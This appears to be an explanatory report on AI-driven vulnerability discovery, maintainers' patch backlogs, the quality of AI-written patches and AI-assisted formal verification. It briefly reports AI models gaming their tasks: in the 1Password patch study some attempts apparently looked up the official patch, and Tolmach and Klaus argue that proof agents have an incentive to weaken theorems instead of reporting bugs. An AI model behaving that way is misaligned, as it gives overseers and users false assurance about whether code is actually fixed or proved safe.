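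Better direction can also help older models find more flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes work on the Linux kernel by Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University. Their benchmark was a press report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found 479 kernel flaws. The team found about 300 with earlier GPT models, then about 600 after organising the models' work in stages, as Anthropic had done. Training the models on the properties of known flaws raised the number to about 1,000, more than the team could properly report. The article doesn't say how severe these flaws were or how many were among Anthropic's 479, so the numbers don't show what share Mythos Preview had missed. But OpenAI's system later wrote working exploits for 948 kernel flaws, and it would be hard to argue from these results that Linux was close to running out of flaws.

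The Firefox results come closest to supporting the 70–80% estimate. By April, Claude Mythos Preview and the Claude model before it had found 194 high-severity flaws there, and OpenAI's newer model found 81 more in the autumn. If those 81 were all that remained, the earlier searches had found about 71% of the total. A better model would lower that percentage by finding more flaws, but some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, and excluding those would raise the percentage.

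*Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposes a more general test based on how old flaws are when people find them. If tools can find nearly everything, the old flaws should soon be gone and new reports should concern only recent mistakes. The average age of curl's known vulnerabilities should then fall, and the number of bug fixes should fall after a while too. Neither had begun to fall by April 2026. Stenberg cautions that one project is weak evidence. Half a year later, though, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg still saw no end to the reports and didn't expect their number to fall for several months.

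Josh Aas expects faster progress. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), he guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. ISRG, the Internet Security Research Group, is the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Aas reasons that the number of flaws is finite and each repair removes one, although a project that reached zero would probably not know it. Curl's experience in the autumn makes 95% look too high as a general figure, but it might still be right for severe flaws in a few well-funded programs.

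### How new flaws replace old ones

Each repair lowers the number by one only if it doesn't introduce another flaw, and programmers change software for many other reasons too. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats a system's undiscovered flaws as a pool that drains and refills:

dU/dt = η − d − χ

U is the number of undiscovered flaws, and dU/dt is how fast it changes. New flaws enter at the rate η (eta), and people discover flaws at the rate d. The last term, χ (chi), covers flaws that disappear without being reported, for example when a company retires a program or rewrites part of it. Besides new code, new flaws can also come from updated libraries, changed settings and new ways of using old software. The calendar library's flaw, for example, began to count toward U in 2016, when emailed invitations started to reach a routine that nobody had touched since 2011.

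Faghani assumes that people find more flaws when more remain, and that AI multiplies their rate of discovery. Suppose 100 new flaws enter a system each year, rewriting removes 20, and searchers find flaws at a yearly rate equal to half the number remaining. That number settles at 160, where searchers find 80 a year and rewriting removes the other 20. If AI then makes the search ten times as effective, searchers at first find flaws at a rate of 800 a year, but discoveries fall back to 80 a year as the number remaining drops to 16.

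In this example, the faster search leaves a tenth as many flaws for attackers to find, and the average flaw stays undiscovered for about two months instead of 19. But once the initial rush of discoveries is over, maintainers have as many flaws to repair each year as before. The very high counts of 2026 could be such a rush. If so, they will fall even if programmers keep making mistakes at the same rate, and the level they fall to will depend mostly on how quickly new flaws are added.

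V8 shows how high that level can be. The two Google tools that Groß compared look for flaws in newly added code. In six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to fixes and Fuzzilli found 37. All were in this one browser component, which already had an elaborate testing system.

A discovered flaw leaves Faghani's pool but joins a backlog until someone repairs it. Faghani simulated networks of 260 connected systems in which AI sped up discovery by as much as ten times. Once useful discoveries exceeded repair capacity, the backlog grew quickly and attackers compromised important systems sooner. Faghani then tested two remedies on a network with a few heavily connected systems, with discovery running at eight times the normal speed. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, making it harder for a break-in to spread between systems gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. According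 to the paper's abstract, limiting the spread can work better than faster repair alone in such networks, but in this test faster repair gave the lower risk score. Because the simulation used invented data, it can show how backlogs might cause harm but not how large the effect is in practice.

Review before release lowers η for the software that people use. A flaw that a developer catches then never reaches customers, so nobody has to install a patch and no attacker can learn from one. Such review also makes creative search less worrying than Lohn and Jackson feared, if developers can afford enough of it before each release. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects defenders to have the advantage in new software if tools that find and patch flaws become part of ordinary development. Schneier is less confident about old software and lists the number and subtlety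 of its remaining flaws among the main unknowns. The flaws that survive will probably be hard to find, which will make them more valuable to attackers.

Developers can also raise χ by removing a whole class of flaws at once. Gaynor once helped a team whose program, a few hundred thousand lines long, built every database query by joining pieces of text, which let outsiders insert their own commands. The team wrote a single function that handled queries safely, moved every query to it and set up an automatic check to reject any other method. This and similar work removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and kept them from coming back. Gaynor says such general repairs would work for six of the ten most common causes of flaws that attackers were known to have used in 2025, including the top three.

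Someone has to do the work of finding and fixing the flaws. Aas expects the vast majority of projects that lack the means or motivation for a thorough AI review to become extremely vulnerable, because attackers will be able to search their code cheaply. Some projects have the resources to review their own code but not the libraries it depends on. Others could find and fix their flaws but could not get the update to their users in a reasonable time.

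## Getting from a reported flaw to a repaired machine

The argument's second premise is that repairs reach real machines. AI has made searching for flaws much faster, but triage, reporting, patching, release and installation still mostly wait for a person, often a volunteer.

### Where findings wait

The most detailed public record of these stages is Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it showed 37,966 candidate findings, a count of every crash or suspected flaw that a model recorded, checked or not.

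Triage creates the first queue. By November, the six outside security firms that check Anthropic's findings had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws, about one in six of the total, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Only 1,862 findings had gone on to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were already known or were flaws the maintainer was unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

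Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. In all, 680 projects received 5,087 reports. Maintainers replied to 3,635 of them and patched 629 of the flaws. The dashboard opened in May, and Coopersmith (2026) copied its first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so later figures can be compared with them.

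| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in five months, but the number without one tripled.

The patch rate was slightly higher for serious flaws. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons why the number was so low. Most of the reports were still well within the 90-day disclosure period. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, which leaves Anthropic to discover the fix. The reports were also adding to the work of people who already had too much.

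The 90 days have since run out for everything Anthropic reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 early reports, 967 would have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the 967 were probably duplicates or false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without checking them, but those are unlikely to account for all 967.

A shortage of maintainers' time is the likelier explanation. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, estimated that reading each report takes 30 minutes to an hour, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news story. At that rate, the hobbyist maintainer of Radare2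 would need between five and nine full working weeks to read the 372 reports he or she received from Anthropic's scanning service, before making any repairs. Maintainers also receive reports from many other senders. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, describes researchers using the code-hosting site's private reporting channel on a record scale.

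### The dispute over the ledger

On 9 November 2026, the security vendor VulnCheck published a much harsher reading of Anthropic's record, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher, Patrick Garrity, worked mainly from the dashboard's ledger, which lists individual findings. The ledger included only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had marked 217 of the listed findings as fixed. Since 8 September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

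Garrity also objected that Anthropic's claimed rate of real flaws had risen from 90.8% to 94.2%, even though more than 1,600 entries in the ledger were duplicates and the company had withdrawn another 419. Garrity added that Curl's developers had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service, saying they were not vulnerabilities, and that attackers were known to have used two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities Garrity could credit to Anthropic.

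VulnCheck sells security products and keeps its own list of exploited flaws, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, as Anthropic does. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment before publication. Anthropic's definitions answer some of the criticism, though.

The figure of 217 leaves out some fixes. For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic first publishes only a hash, a fingerprint calculated from a written description of the flaw. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that Anthropic had the finding on that date, but it doesn't reveal the flaw. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes, by custom about 45 days after a patch appears. Poireault reports 4,866 ledger entries that maintainers had received but not fixed.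 Adding the 217 makes 5,083, almost exactly the number of reports on the dashboard. But the dashboard lists 629 patches, so roughly 400 patched flaws seem to be in the ledger as reported rather than fixed. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. If the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only when its window closes, the 15 new fixes since September are a poor guide to how many patches maintainers wrote in that time.

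Neither number includes repairs that companies make to their own private code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its tools, running the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company's developers can change their own code as soon as they agree on a fix, whereas a report of a flaw in open-source code usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and then wait for a volunteer. Anthropic didn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, and outsiders can't check whether the repairs worked. Still, patches seem to come much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code.

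Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, most of which no maintainer has seen. The share of reported flaws that have been patched is a fairer measure of how well maintainers are keeping up, and it is still low at 12% (629 of 5,087).

The glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. A flaw that somebody else had already reported would normally be among the 419 withdrawals. Garrity therefore partly misread the rise in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

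That doesn't help the maintainers, because Anthropic had already sent them many of the duplicates. In October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly. The November total was only 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. A maintainer who receives the same flaw twice has to read both reports to discover the duplicate. Anthropic's 94.2% also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It measures how often a reviewed finding is correct, not how often a report is worth a maintainer's time. For example, most of the scanning service's reports to curl described real bugs, but few of those bugs were vulnerabilities.

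The two exploited flaws are hard to interpret. They make up 0.45% of the 442, while about 0.2% of all vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 are on the US government's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck keeps a different list, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but Anthropic's flaws don't look unusually harmless. A low number could also mean that maintainers patched the flaws before attackers noticed them, which is the project's goal.

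### Sending fewer and better reports

Doing more of the work before a report reaches maintainers can save them time. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The pilot began with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked, private reports to six open-source projects.

A Microsoft model did the initial scan, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a specific repair for it. This took about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in official releases, according to 商傳媒.

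A rate of 56% is far better than Anthropic's 12%, but the six projects were not typical. They all came from a GitHub programme that funds open-source security, and had agreed to take part. The method also takes a lot of expert time. If one team spent two days on each of the 680 projects in Anthropic's programme, it would need more than five working years to cover them all once. Even in this pilot, a maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

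Microsoft's researchers had a similar result with the Linux kernel, which has many paid developers. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes 59 reports that led to 38 fixes being merged into the kernel's code. A merged fix still has to reach the versions of Linux that people run.

In October 2026, Anthropic instead offered open-source maintainers a scanner that skips human review (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). It did so because its models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that sign up get free, periodic scans by the company's strongest models and receive the reports as soon as each scan is done. The reports to curl and Radare2 came from this service.

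The scanner removes the queue at Anthropic by moving triage to the maintainers, which is Garrity's objection. Maintainers have to opt in, however, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service's information page, recommends doing so only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It also favours established projects that many others depend on. The scanner is therefore much more useful to well-organised projects than to a volunteer with a day job and a backlog of unread reports, whose library may be just as widely used.

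Money could help those volunteers more. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects and partly to automate the patching. If the credits pay for the use of AI models, they will relieve maintainers only as far as AI can write trustworthy repairs.

### Whether AI can write the patches

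Models write plausible patches quickly, which makes them appealing for clearing the backlog, but it is hard to test how good the patches are. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) points out that most earlier research on insecure AI code used coding exercises or isolated snippets, which lack the complications of a real project. Tests on older flaws can also mislead, because a model may have seen the official fix in its training data and can repeat it without working out the repair.

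The password-manager company 1Password tried to avoid both problems in a study called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"). Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the study. The researchers chose six real flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. One of them told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the flaws had to be serious enough for defenders to want a quick fix, and less than two months old so that models wouldn't know the answer. A complete repair also had to involve several files, functions or routes through the code.

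The researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six flaws. For each flaw, they used three technical setups and nine sets of instructions, and repeated every combination 20 times. Each model produced 540 patches per flaw, for a total of 6,480 across both models. Some instructions gave correct advice about the cause and the repair, while others were deliberately wrong. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the official patch, leaving 6,080.

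They had expected a success rate above 67%. Only 26.0% of the patches removed the flaw without doing other damage. Another 20.1% removed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% failed on security. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks that group down: 49.3% of all patches left a way to exploit the original flaw, 2.3% fixed it but added a new one, and 2.2% left the original flaw in place and added another.

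More than a third of the patches that did remove the flaw were fragile. They blocked the known attack route but left the dangerous component in place, where someone might reach it another way. A maintainer who tested such a patch against the original report would see the attack fail and could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

The share of clean patches rose to 31% when the models had only carefully checked advice and fell to 15% when the advice was wrong about the cause or the repair. So a careless AI-written report can take up a maintainer's time and then mislead the model that writes the patch. But even with good advice, more than two-thirds of the patches had something wrong with them.

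Each attempt cost $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's, so at the average success rate a clean patch costs about $8 to $11. That doesn't include paying an expert who understands the program to find the one patch in four that is clean. Anthropic commented on the study that models now generate patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended testing patches by running the program instead of just reading the code, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers.

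The results are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary flaw. The six flaws were unusually complex, and many real repairs are as small as the calendar library's one-line patch. The figures also combine results from good and bad instructions. The researchers used the tools' default settings and limited the cost, and 1Password later acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have held the models back. Better models and more thorough testing might raise the success rate a good deal. For complicated flaws in important software, though, the study is a strong reason not to install a patch that only a model has checked.

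### After the patch is published

As with the calendar library, a published patch leaves people who haven't installed it more exposed, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Keeping the code private doesn't fully prevent this, since companies still have to send the new version to customers, who may include attackers.

Open-source projects have an additional difficulty because they commonly develop in public, so a repair may be visible in the shared code for days or weeks before the project releases a version that ordinary users can install. In the GitHub pilot, the repairs for 41 of the 55 repaired flaws were not yet in an official release. If those repairs were in the public code, attackers could study them before users had a release to install. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can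 now turn such public clues into working exploits, so keeping a flaw secret until the official announcement is less useful. Madhavapeddy concludes that projects need to patch and release faster.

People can't install a patch until it is released, so delaying the release isn't a real alternative to getting them to install it quickly. Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging library, is a well-known example of slow patching. A researcher privately reported it to the library's maintainers in November 2021, and they had a patch ready when they announced the flaw on 9 December. Security teams worked around the clock, but four months later the internet was still full of vulnerable systems, as Lohn and Jackson recall in their 2022 report.

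Lohn and Jackson modelled the race between defenders and attackers. They describe installation with a simple curve:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/144)

About 19% of machines have installed a patch 30 days after it becomes available, half after 100 days and 92% after a year. Meanwhile, attackers write exploits. In the data Lohn and Jackson used, about half of all flaws had an exploit within 50 days.

An attacker needs both an exploit and a machine without the patch, so the model multiplies the share of flaws that have an exploit by the share of machines that are unpatched. If a patch is available from the start, 71% of machines still don't have it on day 50, and 51% of flaws have an exploit. The chance that an attacker could exploit a randomly chosen flaw on a randomly chosen machine is then 36%. Lohn and Jackson add a delay for writing the patch, which raises the risk to a peak of 41% on day 55. The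 risk is still 8.5% after a year.

They then changed the speed of each stage to represent better technology:

| Change | Peak exposure | Exposure on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write patches instantly | about 13% lower | about 20% lower |
| Users install patches five times faster | about 25% lower | roughly a fifth of the original level |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | not given | 60% higher |
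| Both patches and exploits appear instantly | not given | 30% higher |

The report gives the day-100 improvement from faster installation as a "400 percent" decrease. Exposure can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must mean that the original exposure was about five times the new one.

The bottom row of the table shows what happens if AI lets both sides write code instantly. More machines are exposed on day 100 than without AI, because every flaw now has an exploit and half the machines still haven't installed the patch. Equal progress in writing code therefore favours attackers in this model. Lohn and Jackson concluded that technology for installing patches should take priority over technology for writing them.

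People have reasons for installing patches slowly. Some need to keep their systems online, and an update that breaks a hospital's appointment system may do as much harm as an attack. The one in five AI-written patches that fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour would make administrators more cautious still. Lohn and Jackson suggest that better ways of testing patches could give administrators more confidence to install them quickly.

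The installation curve rests on research from 2015, and automatic updates have since become more common on phones and browsers. Elsewhere, patching seems not to have become much faster. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. That is close to the curve's 100 days, even though organisations have most reason to fix these flaws quickly. Industrial systems are patched more slowly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run the computers controlling physical equipment in critical infrastructure. Only 15% of them applied patches at least monthly. Just under half named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and about as many named downtime. An organisation that patches every three months leaves a new flaw open for about six weeks on average,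 even if it installs every available patch.

The model also covers only flaws that became public before a patch existed, about one in five in the older data, and this limitation has become more important since 2022. Developers patched about 80% of those flaws within two months, so writing patches faster didn't help much. Anthropic's record suggests that many open-source projects no longer get patches that quickly. Thousands of reported flaws have no patch, and attackers with similar AI models may be finding the same flaws while they are still secret. Installing patches is probably still the slower stage for well-funded products such as Windows, but writing them may be slower for a library with one volunteer.

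### Keeping ahead of attackers

Lohn and Jackson assume that a single exploit puts every unpatched machine at risk. In practice, attackers also copy one another, so a flaw that stays open can attract more and more of them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this growth. As an example of how fast it can be, the paper cites a 2026 campaign in which hundreds of AI agents produced the first successful attack in under four hours.

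In the model, new flaws appear at random, and defenders take some time to discover each one. Discovered flaws join a queue, and defenders patch them in the order they found them. Meanwhile, attackers discover the flaw too. Each active attacker draws in others at a certain rate, exploits the flaw and leaves. The attackers' growth rate, κ (kappa), is the rate at which they attract newcomers minus the rate at which they leave, so their number grows when κ is positive.

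The main result is a threshold. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ

where δ (delta) is the rate at which defenders discover a flaw, μ (mu) is the number of flaws they can patch in a given time and γ (gamma) is the number of new flaws that appear in that time. The difference μ − γ is the spare patching capacity, which determines how quickly the queue moves.

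The condition comes from comparing two exponential rates. The number of attackers on an open flaw grows like e^(κt), while the chance that the flaw is still open shrinks at the slower of the two defensive rates. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time collect so many exploits that the average is infinite. A typical flaw still gets a finite number of exploits, but a few neglected ones dominate the total. The flaw in the hospital's appointment system seems to be one of these.

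Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which AI doubles the abilities of both attackers and defenders. At first, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the defenders' discovery rate is 0.25 and their spare patching capacity is 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed the attackers' growth rate, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. After the doubling, spare patching capacity rises to 1.20 and the discovery rate to 0.50, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55. Because the discovery rate is now below the attackers' growth rate, the expected number of exploits has no limit.

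The result depends heavily on which rates double. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers attract others, from 0.40 to 0.80, but keep the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and leaves at 0.25, so the difference between the two rates more than triples. If AI also doubled the second rate, the number of attackers would grow at a rate of 0.30, and the same formula would give about seven exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. The example therefore proves only that equal improvements can make things worse. The paper also analyses attackers who gradually lose interest in a flaw. There, the expected number of exploits is always finite as long as defenders keep up with the queue.

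The model is useful for deciding how to divide a fixed budget between discovery and patching. Defenders do best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity, so anyone well ahead on one should spend more on the other. For open-source projects with thousands of unpatched reports, that means paying for repairs before paying for another scan. The model still overstates how well defenders do, because it counts a flaw as gone once its patch is complete. On real machines, the number of attackers can keep growing until somebody installs the patch.

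## Proving software correct with AI

Searching a program can turn up flaws but can't show that none are left, so it's worth searching again whenever a better model comes out. A proof can rule out one kind of flaw. If someone proves that no input makes a program read outside its own memory, even a better model can't find such an input. An attacker then has to look for a false assumption behind the proof or for a different kind of flaw.

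Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. In 1994 a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers wrongly. According to *Writing Proofs* (2026), the error affected fewer than one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, and Intel's testing had missed it. Anyone who had tried to prove the division method correct before Intel made the chips would have got stuck at the error.

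### How a proof works

Formal verification involves a specification, a program, a proof and a checker. The program might, for instance, be a function that adds up a list of n numbers. The computer numbers the list's positions from 0 to n − 1, so anything stored at position n belongs to something else.

The *specification* states exactly what must hold. In this example, it requires that, for every list, each position i the function reads satisfies 0 ≤ i < n.

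The program starts with i = 0. While i < n, it reads the number at position i, adds it to a running total, and increases i by 1.

The proof has to cover lists of every length, so it relies on i never being below 0 or above n. This is true at the start, when i = 0. If it is true before a step, the read falls inside the list, because the program reads only when i < n. Raising i by 1 then gives at most n, so the condition is still true before the next step. The same reasoning applies to every step, however long the list is.

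The *checker* is a small program that tests whether each line of the proof follows from earlier ones. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly written i ≤ n, a common error that makes the function read one position too far. The proof requires i < n when the function reads, but the program guarantees only i ≤ n, so the checker rejects the proof.

This makes proofs a good task for AI. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. AI-written patches have no such safeguard, and most of those in 1Password's study were faulty.

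A proof depends on its assumptions, though. In 2011 someone could have proved the calendar library safe by assuming that titles never exceed 100 characters, which was true of the one program that used it. The proof would still have been valid in 2016, but it would not have covered emailed invitations with longer titles. It would have helped only if the programmer who added those invitations had been required to prove that the assumption still held.

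### What proofs cost before AI

The usual yardstick is seL4, a very small operating system kernel. *What is verified software?* reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, verifying Radare2, the hobbyist's project with over a million lines, would take more than 2,000 person-years.

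New features and new processors need further proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, reports that it finished two large proofs this year. In June it proved the correctness of a version for machines, such as cars, that mix critical and less critical tasks, but only on RISC-V processors. In August it finished proving that, on 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation. Governments pay for much of this work. Britain's NCSC supported the August proof, DARPA's PROVERS programme is funding the transfer of the June proof to Arm, and Germany's Cyberagentur funds work on versions that use several processor cores.

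AI has quickly reduced the human labour needed to prove software correct. When the verification company Galois wrote *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed a human "project manager" to guide it. In July 2025, Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. It now says it wouldn't be surprised if agents could do more than 95% of that proof automatically, though this is a guess.

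### Proofs for software in wide use

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Compiled code is the machine instructions that a processor runs, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

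The project avoided much of the work of writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests, which are small programs written with the expectation that the library will not crash. Claude had to prove that no input would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it did so for 239 of these programs. The work took a few weeks, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the results.

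The proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever test a tiny fraction of them. A proof of this kind would have exposed the calendar library's missing length check, as long as the test program called the routine that copies titles.

Some libraries had bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude had to patch them before it could prove the code correct. Those proofs cover the patched versions, so users benefit only once they install the patch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes. Anthropic is presumably holding back the others because they would point to flaws that are still unpatched.

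The remaining conditions are fairly restrictive. Each proof assumes a program that does one thing at a time, so it doesn't cover flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations. It also assumes a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux, and it doesn't cover parts of a library that the fuzz test never calls. The compiled code is for RISC-V, while most personal computers use x86 processors, which have a more complicated set of instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what is probably the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program from start to finish, so future proofs may not be limited to RISC-V.

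Comparing a few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years would be misleading. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, whereas a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such flaws, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. For example, a calendar may run smoothly while showing one user's private appointments to another.

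Google DeepMind has proved stronger properties for one important program, the software library that encrypts Signal's messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that verified security properties of the library, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read older messages. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified machine code for Arm processors.

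The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read because the proof checker Lean has checked them. People must still trust the roughly 26,000 lines that contain the specifications and a description of the processor's behavior. Human experts guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Reviewing these lines of dense mathematics is a serious job, but they make up only about 1/250 of the whole.

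### Moving old code to safer languages

Developers can also avoid memory errors by moving a program from C into a language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most such errors. Rewriting by hand is slow, but AI could make it much faster. In a project featured at AI Engineer (2026), an industry conference, AI converted the widely used compression library zlib from C to Lean in about a week. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the new version could include proofs of its correctness.

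Runtime Verification, a software verification company, rewrote in Rust some Linux code that reads structured data. It tested the code on generated inputs, used tools to convert the Rust into Lean, and proved that for every input the code either returns normally, stops in a controlled way or runs forever. The proof rules out the unpredictable behaviour that attackers exploit to take over a machine, but not inputs that make the code hang. The company notes that much of the result follows from using Rust's safe features.

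Rust code can switch off some of the compiler's checks where it needs direct control of memory, and Rust's own standard library does this in places. A mistake in one of those places may affect every program that relies on it. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a public contest to verify the library, launched with Amazon's cloud division in November 2024. Translating code into Rust and proving it correct therefore work well together, since the compiler handles the easy parts and people can concentrate their proofs on the rest.

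### What a proof leaves open

The zlib project shows how easily a specification can omit something. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem applies only to data smaller than 1 GiB, a limit the plain-language version leaves out. A larger omission is that a program that did nothing would also satisfy the equation, because leaving data unchanged twice returns the original. The equation also doesn't cover a malicious file from someone else, since it concerns only files the program compressed itself. Further theorems can cover these cases, but somebody has to think of them.

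Experts miss such problems too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

AI-written specifications can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. An AI tool translated the claim into Lean but specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition can never hold, so the Lean version was provable. A theorem that a library never crashes on files that are both empty and ten characters long would be true for the same reason, but useless because no such file exists.

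Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. They argue that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of reporting the bug. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells the expertise they say is still necessary, but their examples are easy to check.

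Some proofs are about a separate description of the program, and that description may be wrong. A proof about the list function might treat i as an ordinary whole number that can grow without limit. Real counters have a maximum, and the Firefox flaw triggered by a table with too many rows occurred because a counter exceeded it. Tolmach and Klaus cite tests in which leading models described real systems in a formal language. The descriptions scored near 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for matching the code.

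In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) tried to reduce this risk while copying the main Python interpreter into Lean. Their agents tested each copied function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. By 9 November they had covered 16% of the interpreter. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described ways that ordinary Python code could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. So even a proof project that is far from complete can be a good way to find flaws. Proofs about machine code avoid copying the program, but they need an accurate description of the processor.

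Even an accurate description covers only what its writers included. Software proved correct could still have given wrong answers on a 1994 Pentium, because the chip got some divisions wrong. A description may also leave out timing, which can leak secrets. A program that checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one takes slightly longer when a guess begins correctly. It always gives the right answer, but an attacker who measures the delay can work out the password one letter at a time.

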